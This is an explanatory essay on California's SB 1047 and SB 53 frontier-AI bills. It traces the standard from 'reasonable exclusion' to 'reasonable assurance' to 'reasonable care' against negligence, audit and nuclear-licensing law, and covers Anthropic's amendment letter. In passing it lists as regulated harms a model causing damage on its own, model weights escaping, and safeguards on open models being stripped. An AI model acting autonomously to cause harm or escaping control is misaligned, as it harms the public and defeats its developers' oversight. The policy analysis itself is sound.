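# From Reasonable Assurance to Reasonable Care to Transparency: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

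## The legal terms: reasonable care, reasonable assurance and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Both bills identify a frontier model mainly by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Probably no existing model reached that threshold when Wiener chose it, so SB 1047 was about models that companies expected to build soon. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, includes his estimate that the largest training runs until then had used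 about a tenth as much computation.

Most of the argument over the bills concerned what a developer should owe the public, and it focused on a few phrases much older than AI. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" come from the law of negligence. "Reasonable assurance" is used in auditing and in the licensing of nuclear reactors. The committee wrote early on that although reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that the bill was arguably hard to interpret.

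### Negligence

Negligence is civil liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and a plaintiff who wins usually receives money. The claim has four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused an injury, and the plaintiff suffered harm as a result. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction on these elements, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists only three things the plaintiff must prove: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Duty is not on the list because the judge decides it.

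California's duty of reasonable care rests on one sentence of Civil Code section 1714(a), which dates from 1872. It makes everyone responsible for an injury to someone else that results from a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. Ordinary care here means reasonable care. The only industry the section mentions is the gun industry, in a later sentence saying that designing, distributing or marketing firearms is not exempt. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed section 1714(a) as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047. On the face of the statute, then, AI developers in California owed a duty of care before anyone drafted a bill about them.

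Judges can make exceptions to the duty of reasonable care, but only for good reason. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed considerations that might justify an exception, including the foreseeability of the harm, the closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury, the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community, and the availability of insurance. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the court explained that judges should weigh these for a whole category of conduct, because whether a particular defendant could have foreseen a particular accident is a question for the jury.

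Two limits on the duty of care matter for AI. First, a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from third parties unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Several of the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent would involve a third party, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon. This is one reason the reach of ordinary negligence law over AI developers is less certain than the wording of section 1714 suggests. Second, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court found no duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property.

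A jury normally decides whether a defendant breached the duty. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), jurors ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and either an act or a failure to act can be negligent. The instruction does not list required precautions. The California Supreme Court gave some guidance in *Flowers v. Torrance Memorial Hospital Medical Center* (1994), holding that the standard never changes but the amount of care it requires rises with the risk. A driver owes the same reasonable care on an empty road and outside a school at closing time, but has to do much more to meet it outside the school. On this reasoning, reasonable care requires a great deal from a company whose product could kill thousands of people.

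"Unreasonable risk" is part of the same body of law. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, defines negligence as conduct below the legal standard for protecting others against "unreasonable risk of harm". The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, and driving, surgery and electricity all carry some. A risk is unreasonable when it is too great to be justified. The phrase therefore describes a danger, while reasonable care describes how someone acts when facing one. Every main version of SB 1047 banned releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

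### How a court decides what was reasonable

The best-known attempt to make reasonableness precise came out of a harbour accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

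Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. A barge in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs constantly shifted the vessels about, was fairly likely to come loose, and keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was cheap. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. It could recover in full for the damage from the collision itself, which the attendant could not have prevented.

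The formula is hard to apply to a catastrophic loss when its probability is unknown. Suppose that $2 million of extra testing would prevent a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, the threshold for such attacks in SB 1047. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, P × L is $5 million, and a developer who skips the tests is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L is $500,000, and skipping them is reasonable. The result changes at 1 in 250. Hand could estimate the probability of a barge accident from long experience of barges in New York harbour, but for a kind of attack that has never happened, nobody has records that would distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

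Hand offered the algebra tentatively, to make the idea clearer, but economists later gave it much more weight. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, note that the law-and-economics literature treats the case as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to determine negligence, and they argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the modern version. The modern version usually compares the cost of a little more precaution with the expected loss it would avert. California's standard jury instruction on reasonable care contains no formula, and *Carroll Towing*, a federal case about a barge, does not bind the state's courts. The formula is better read as a description of what a careful person weighs than as a calculation for jurors.

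Jurors also hear evidence about what others in the trade do. The classic ruling on such evidence is another of Hand's shipping cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The government broadcast weather predictions by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter in the Delaware Breakwater after hearing a forecast or seeing others turn aside. The two tugs had only their masters' private radio sets, which were out of order. Only one tug line supplied radios, but Hand still held the two tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and the courts have the final say on what the law requires. Radios were cheap and reliable enough, and since some companies had already thought them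 necessary, he was ready to conclude that the others were too slack.

California courts take a similar approach. In *Richards v. Relles* the Court of Appeal held that following custom does not excuse a defendant unless the custom itself is consistent with due care. In *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022) the trial judge told jurors that they could consider customs in the community when deciding whether the defendant had acted reasonably, and the Court of Appeal let the verdict stand. This matters for AI because in July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested both internally and externally before release. A developer that skipped such tests would have trouble justifying that, and one that ran them could still lose if a court found the whole industry's testing inadequate.

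### Reasonable assurance

Auditors tell investors whether a company's accounts are right. They cannot check every transaction, so the profession settled on a standard short of certainty. The main American standard on the general responsibilities of auditors of public companies is *AS 1000* (2024), issued by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter. It describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the accounting profession's own institute originally developed the standards that contained this idea, and the PCAOB took them over in 2003.

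The same audit standard separately requires due professional care, which, according to the PCAOB, concerns what auditors do and how well they do it. Reasonable assurance is the confidence that this work should produce by reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. Even a diligent auditor who cannot gather sufficient evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

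In nuclear law, the regulator must have reasonable assurance of safety before anyone can run a reactor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) concerned an experimental breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had given a company permission to build the plant but not yet to operate it. To grant the construction permit, the commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public. It left the definitive safety finding for the operating licence, which required a final hazards report showing that the finished design gave reasonable assurance on health and safety. The Court approved this two-step procedure, which let the commission permit construction on partial knowledge because the plant had to pass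 a stricter check before it could operate.

The wording was still in use in 1985. That year Judge Ginsburg, writing for a federal appeals court, described a rule under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only after finding reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. That finding covers how people will act in an accident as well as what the machinery can do.

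An independent auditor judges whether confidence in a company's accounts is justified, and a public regulator does the same for a nuclear reactor. Wiener's mid-2024 drafts of SB 1047 borrowed the phrase "reasonable assurance" but defined it differently, roughly as well-founded confidence short of certainty, and left the developer to reach that confidence about its own model.

### Conduct or confidence, before or after, acting or disclosing

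The drafts of the two bills differ in three ways, and knowing these differences makes most of the dispute over the bills easier to follow.

Reasonable care is a duty about conduct, while reasonable assurance requires a certain level of confidence. Suppose a developer runs every test known to experts on a new model and finds that it gives some help towards making a pathogen, but nobody can tell how much. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court would ask whether a careful company would have released the model after the same tests and safeguards. Under a duty of reasonable assurance, the developer would have to hold the model back, however diligent it had been, because it would lack the required confidence. In practice the two standards may produce closer results, because the care required rises with the risk, and a jury could well find that a careful company would also have waited. They differ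 most when nobody knows how large the risk is. Uncertainty tends to help the defendant in a negligence case, because the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, but it delays an applicant for a reactor licence, because the regulator can't grant one until it can make its finding.

Negligence law imposes a constant duty, but nobody has a claim until harm occurs. The barge owners could not have sued over a tug's broken radio if it had caused them no loss. A legislature can write a duty that officials enforce before harm occurs, as with reactors, or it can impose the duty early and reserve most of the remedies for later. SB 1047 took the second approach. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024 imposed obligations on developers before training and again before release, but the attorney general could obtain a court order only in response to harm or an imminent risk or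 threat to public safety.

A statute of this kind can also affect a lawsuit over an accident. Under negligence per se, described in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the law aimed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the law aimed to protect. The defendant can still offer an excuse. Obeying the law creates no matching presumption of reasonable care, so a company can comply with every statute and still be negligent.

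Finally, a duty to act differs from a duty to disclose. If the owner of the two tugs had only had to disclose, it could have complied by posting a notice that its boats carried no working radios. Cargo owners might then have hired someone else or insisted on radios, but the notice alone would not have warned the masters of the gale. A duty to disclose is easier to enforce, because it is much easier to establish whether a company published its safety plan than whether the plan was good enough, but a company with a poor plan can comply by describing it accurately.

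## February to July 2024: from excluding danger to reasonable assurance

In its first form, SB 1047 required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could rule out that the model would be dangerous. If it could, most of the bill no longer applied to that model; otherwise, it had to adopt a list of safeguards. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists nine versions that the legislature printed between 7 February and 3 July 2024. Over those five months, it replaced this test with a requirement that every developer's safety plan provide "reasonable assurance".

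### The positive safety determination

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training.

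A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of the catastrophes that the bill called critical harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them
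- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

An ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", so a model that merely repeated a chemistry textbook would not qualify. But an ability still counted if it appeared only after outside experts deliberately brought it out by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data).

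The developer therefore had to rule out, before the model existed, dangers that might appear only after someone else had altered it. A developer could make the determination more easily by comparison, if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a positive determination, or than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that under a later version of the bill the same rule would, in principle, require only organisations training the most powerful models to argue their case from scratch. Those developers also had the least evidence, since nobody had yet tested a model as capable as theirs.

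A developer that made the determination had to send the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining its basis. The determination gave no protection if it was unreasonable, meaning that it was wrong because the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. The bill defined foreseeability more narrowly than negligence law does. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government safety body, or a testing organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release.

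A developer that could not exclude the danger could still train its model, but first had to put safeguards in place. It needed cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated adversaries, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. It had to implement all "covered guidance", which included government guidance, industry best practice and standards from recognised bodies. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for compliance, give the state a copy and review the protocol every year.

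The February text already required this protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would either not produce a model with a hazardous capability or have safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harms. So the bill began with two levels of confidence. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger to avoid the safeguards, but if it accepted them, its protocol needed to provide only "reasonable assurance." After training, that developer had to test the model and could then make a positive determination based on the results.

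### The limited duty exemption

The 20 March version added some protection for developers that made a good-faith error in their determination. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they would count as complying if they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they had met the other requirements. The 8 April amendments changed the definition of a covered model but not the test.

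The 16 April amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". Previously a developer "shall determine" whether it could make the determination, but now it "may determine" whether its model qualified for the exemption. A developer could therefore skip the question and go straight to the safeguards. The new name was more accurate, because the developer gained relief from duties, whereas "positive safety determination" could sound like a finding that the model was safe.

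A developer claiming the exemption still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Two more rounds of amendments, on 30 April and 16 May, kept that wording, and the Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

### Reasonable assurance moves to the centre

The wording changed on 5 June, after the bill had moved from the Senate to the Assembly. Under the amended text, a model qualified for the exemption if its developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that the model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. The amendments also added a definition stating that "reasonable assurance" does "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

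Under a strict reading of the old test, if there was even a small chance that a model could help someone build a weapon, a prosecutor could have argued that the developer had not excluded that possibility. The developer could have answered only by pointing to the word "reasonably." The new wording allowed for some remaining chance and required the developer to have good grounds for confidence despite it.

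The same version made the protocol easier to satisfy. In April the protocol's safeguards had to be sufficient "to prevent critical harms". By 5 June they had to be sufficient to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, a standard a developer can meet even if a harm later occurs.

The bill lost the exemption before the end of the month. On 18 June it came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The committee's staff explained the proposed amendments in *SB 1047* (2024) and found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train it until deciding that it qualified.

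The Chamber was right that a developer could rarely know enough before training to claim the exemption, but wrong that this stopped anyone from training. The exemption was optional by then, and a developer without one could put the safeguards in place, train the model, then test it and claim the exemption. The real flaw was that an exemption before training was practical only for developers who could point to a stronger model that already had one.

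The committee's other, better reason was that SB 1047 assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them from all of its precautions. The amendments, which appeared in the 20 June version, abolished the exemption and applied the same duties to every developer of a covered model.

The assurance requirement now applied only to the safety and security protocol. Before training, a developer had to write a protocol that, if followed, "provides reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative of one, posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to identify specific tests and the results that would be enough to provide that assurance, and describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

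This requirement combines a limit on danger with a level of confidence that the model stays below it. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that its model adds almost nothing to the danger of a biological attack. If the estimate rests on a weekend of testing, the risk may well be acceptable, but the developer lacks reasonable assurance that it is. If months of testing by specialists support the same estimate, the developer could fairly claim reasonable assurance while admitting that the specialists might have missed something.

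The June amendments therefore made the bill stricter in one respect, since developers could no longer avoid the protocol by showing that their models were harmless. But they also made it more lenient by requiring developers to show only that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, rather than that their models lacked dangerous abilities altogether.

The June text also reduced the weight of outside guidance. Since February, the bill had required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", but the June version required them only to "consider" guidance from the state, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other reputable bodies. A second Assembly committee passed the bill on 2 July. The 3 July version kept the reasonable assurance standard, which remained until the August amendments replaced it with reasonable care.

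### The ban on unreasonable risk

Throughout these changes the bill also contained a rule about the model itself. Under the February text, developers without a positive safety determination had to refrain from training a covered model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. They also had to refrain from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual could use it in that way. The release rule did not mention harm that the model might cause on its own.

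The Assembly committee doubted that "refrain" amounted to a ban. It cited a dictionary that defines the word as keeping oneself from following a passing impulse, and argued that a developer might only have to try its best not to release a dangerous model. Under the June text, a developer "shall not" use a covered model commercially or publicly, or make it available for such use, if there is an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative can "cause or enable" a critical harm. This wording covered both a terrorist who gets help from a model and a model that acts without instructions. The June text also replaced the separate ban on training with a duty to take other reasonable measures to keep models from posing unreasonable risks.

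A developer could violate the assurance requirement without violating the ban, and vice versa. A developer without an adequate protocol would have violated the bill even if its model turned out to be harmless. Under the bill's wording, even an excellent protocol, though evidence of preparation, did not permit a developer to release a model that final tests showed could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The developer would have had to reduce the risk first.

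The drafts did not settle whether a risk was unreasonable under the ban based on what the developer knew at the time of release or on what investigators learned after a disaster. If a court used hindsight, a careful developer could break the law by releasing a model whose danger nobody could have found. Negligence law avoids this by judging conduct by what a careful person would have known and done at the time.

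### Who would have enforced it

The February bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology to collect developers' certificates, publish summaries of them, issue guidance and advise the attorney general about possible violations. Unlike the nuclear regulator, the division would not have approved anything in advance, and it could not have sued anyone.

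The attorney general was responsible for bringing lawsuits. The February text required the attorney general to sue ("shall commence" a civil action) if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. The 16 April text instead allowed the attorney general to sue ("may") on finding a violation. A court could order a developer to stop what it was doing or delete a model and its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, but only if harm had occurred or the public was in imminent danger. The attorney general could also seek damages for people who had been harmed.

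A developer could owe civil penalties even if no harm had occurred, for example for training a model without a proper protocol. The February text allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. From 5 June the percentages applied to the market price of the computing power used in training, which is easier to calculate than development cost. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The 5 June version also barred courts from imposing these penalties for violations before 1 January 2026.

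Developers had to report safety incidents to the division within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. The February list included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a dangerous ability, the unauthorised use of such an ability, and a model engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The June amendments limited reporting to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

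The February text required the division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, and from 16 April the instructions were to cover violations of the developer's duties. In drafting them, the division had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, whether it was better or worse than those of comparable developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had measured the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed. Jurors in an ordinary negligence case would hear much the same evidence. So although the standard was reasonable assurance, the drafters already expected jurors to consider care and industry custom.

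The June amendments put the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. From 2027 the division could change the computing threshold for covered models, but not the $100 million cost threshold added on 5 June. From 2028 every developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. Wiener also agreed to keep working on the enforcement rules with the Assembly's judiciary committee.

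### The objection that developers must guarantee safety

Critics often claimed that SB 1047 required assurances that no developer could give. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by Brookings, a Washington research institution, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, lists several versions of the claim. Opponents said that developers would have to "prove," "guarantee" or "certify" that "every possible use" of a model was free of catastrophic harm. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) wrote in a letter opposing the bill that such confidence was "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

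Brookings agreed with the Caltech researchers that nobody could give such a guarantee, but replied that the bill did not require one. When the researchers' letter appeared, the bill required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The rest of the wording also supports Brookings's reply. From June, the assurance concerned only unreasonable risks of critical harm, so a developer did not have to foresee every fraud, insult or piece of bad medical advice its model might produce. Even for mass-casualty weapons, it had to address only unreasonable risks.

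The fear of prison was even less justified, because perjury in California requires a person to willfully state something as true while knowing it is false. Wiener told Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that neither a wrong prediction about a model nor harm from the model would count. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely. It also reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision against developers, which the bill's text could not rule out.

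The objection was stronger against the earlier drafts. Until 5 June the bill did not define reasonable assurance, and the test for the exemption was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. A lawyer advising a cautious company could well have said that this came close to requiring proof. But a company that could not meet the test only had to accept the safeguards, so the claim that developers had to prove their models safe before training them was wrong about every version.

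The definition also didn't specify how much confidence counted as reasonable assurance, only that it could fall short of certainty. A 99 percent chance that a model poses no unreasonable risk falls short of certainty, but so does a 70 percent chance, which few people would accept when the risk is mass casualties. Auditors describe reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance, and a court might have read the bill the same way, but the definition didn't require it to.

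A more serious objection is that no accepted test could support the assurance, even at a modest level of confidence. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, made a version of this argument in a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, saying that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Brookings conceded much of the point, writing that the full capabilities of the most advanced language models are difficult to bring out and that the industry's best practices for doing so were still developing.

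If testers get a model to design a working pathogen, they know it has that ability, but if they fail, they know only that they did not find it with the time and methods they had. A protocol had to state in advance which test results would be sufficient for reasonable assurance, but in 2024 there was no agreed way to decide how many failed attempts were enough.

Modified models made reasonable assurance harder to give. Under the June text, the original developer's assurance also covered derivatives, including copies that someone else had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model a covered one. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have needed assurance about what thousands of strangers might do with them. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited a leaked and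 possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. They compared this with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. On those figures, the original training run was about 65 million times larger than the fine-tuning that could alter the result. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

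The committee's remedy was to let the division revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated. It also argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and the procedures developers already claimed to follow. That answers the complaint that the bill imposed unfamiliar requirements on the industry, but it doesn't show that those procedures are good enough to justify confidence.

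Supporters had a stronger answer in the word "reasonable". The factors for jury instructions referred to measuring risks as far as the state of the art allowed, which suggests that a developer would have had to use the best tests available but could have met the standard even if those tests were imperfect. If they could not justify confidence in a model, the developer would have had to improve its safeguards or hold the model back. Whether that was a fault in the bill or its purpose depends on who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. An accredited auditor would have had a say only from 2028. Until then the developer would have chosen the tests, decided what results were sufficient and certified its own compliance, and the state's main way of disputing that judgement would have been to sue.

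## August 2024: reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance

The July text of SB 1047 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before a vote of the whole Assembly. On 15 August, Wiener accepted a package of amendments there that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Much of the package followed proposals that Anthropic had sent the committee three weeks earlier, although Anthropic had wanted reasonable care to matter only after a catastrophe.

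### Anthropic's letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude, wrote to Buffy Wicks, the committee's chair, that its position was "support if amended". It did not support the bill as it stood, promised to support it if legislators made every change it asked for, and reserved judgement if they made only some.

Anthropic agreed with the reason for the bill. It expected that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and it thought private companies had too little incentive to manage such risks. It also had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had applied to two product launches. It found the burden reasonable for any company able to spend more than $100 million on training a model.

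Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to seek large penalties over the contents of a company's safety plan when nobody had been harmed. It said its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. It argued that since nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, officials who had never built a frontier model might require the wrong ones.

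The letter made the July text sound stricter than it was. Anthropic wrote that a developer's tests had to provide reasonable assurance that a system "will not cause a catastrophe", but the text required assurance only against an unreasonable risk of one. Even so, the attorney general could have sued over whether a plan was good enough, and a court would have had to decide what counted as good enough in a field without settled methods.

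Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would be a factor in deciding whether the company had used "reasonable care". A company whose inadequate plan had materially contributed would share liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack.

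To justify that last point, Anthropic compared models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. Published plans would then document what each company believed reasonable care required.

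Deterrence is weaker when the harm is a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and a developer that does not believe the catastrophe will happen will not worry much about the lawsuit that would follow. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting people who doubted the risks choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril", but most of the peril from an engineered pathogen falls on people outside the company. Anthropic's exception for imminent risks would have helped only if the state had learned of the danger in time.

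### What the committee changed

The committee passed the amended bill by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The legislature printed the new text on 19 August and another revision on 22 August, and both houses passed the bill at the end of the month. Wiener said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that the changes did not reflect "100%" of what Anthropic had requested, but he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" proposals.

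The amendments met Anthropic's requests to drop the Frontier Model Division, the perjury provision and a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and models. The amended bill no longer listed deletion of a model among the orders a court could make, and it placed no obligations on anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) listed requests that legislators had not met. Operators of large computing clusters still had to check their customers' identities, developers still had 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days Anthropic had requested, and Anthropic still considered the whistleblower protections too broad.

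Wiener kept the duties that applied before training and before release but changed the standard for meeting them from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Anthropic had wanted the state to stay out of the contents of safety plans altogether until something went wrong, and had not asked for this change.

Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives two reasons for the change. Models can behave in unexpected ways, so developers cannot foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in tort liability. The first reason addresses the concern that a developer would break the law by failing to predict an unforeseeable harm, although the definition of reasonable assurance already did not require certainty. The second reason is stronger because judges and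 juries apply reasonable care every day, whereas nobody could say how a court would measure a developer's reasonable assurance about its own model.

The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled bill, which is the official copy sent to the governor. The table compares it with the June and July text. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the earlier text's protocol requirement almost word for word.

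| Provision | June and July 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Provides "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Specifies protections that, if they succeed, would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model |
| Tests described before training | Specific tests, and the results that would be enough for reasonable assurance | A testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the risk is unreasonable |
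| Other precautions | Other reasonable measures to keep models from posing unreasonable risks | "Reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" for the same purpose |
| Ban on use or release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model can "cause or enable" a critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one |

As the second row shows, developers no longer had to commit before training to the test results that would count as good enough, a loss that got little attention. Anthropic had complained that no company could describe every test reproducibly before a training run that might last months, and Calvin gave much the same reason for the amendment. Developers instead had to record their specific tests and results before release, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. This addressed the practical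 complaint, but it also let developers see their results before deciding what counted as passing.

### The duty in the enrolled text

The enrolled bill shifted the focus of the protocol requirement, section 22603(a)(3)(A), from the model to the developer's behaviour. The protocol now had to set out what a careful company would do, whereas in July it had to justify confidence that the company would not produce a dangerous model. The words "if successfully implemented" also assumed that the protections would work as planned, so the clause did not require the developer to assess how likely they were to fail. Other provisions partly filled this gap by requiring the developer to follow the protocol as written and review it every year.

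The clause refers to "the developer's duty" as if it already existed, yet no sentence in section 22603 expressly requires a developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model. The drafters may have meant the ordinary duty in negligence law. But a later section refers to reasonable care "as required in Section 22603", which suggests they thought the bill itself imposed the duty.

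Section 22603(a)(8) comes closest to a direct command. After a list of pre-training requirements such as cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and the protocol, it told developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks. A developer that had met every requirement on the list could therefore still have broken the law if a careful company would have done more. Before a developer put a model to use or released it, section 22603(b) also required reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harms and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions back to that model.

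The enrolled bill defines fifteen terms, but not "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", so a court would have had to take their meanings from negligence law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This description is circular, but it makes a reasonable person's judgment the test, so a developer could not have defended a release by showing that the risk was within limits it had set for itself.

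### The ban on unreasonable risk

Section 22603(c) still banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not mention care, so a company that had taken every sensible precaution still could not release its model if an unreasonable risk remained. In most cases the ban and the duty of care would have had the same result, because a careful company does not release a product it knows is unreasonably dangerous. They could differ when the company had no way of knowing about the danger. Like the earlier drafts, the amendments did not settle whether a court should judge the risk by what the developer knew at the time.

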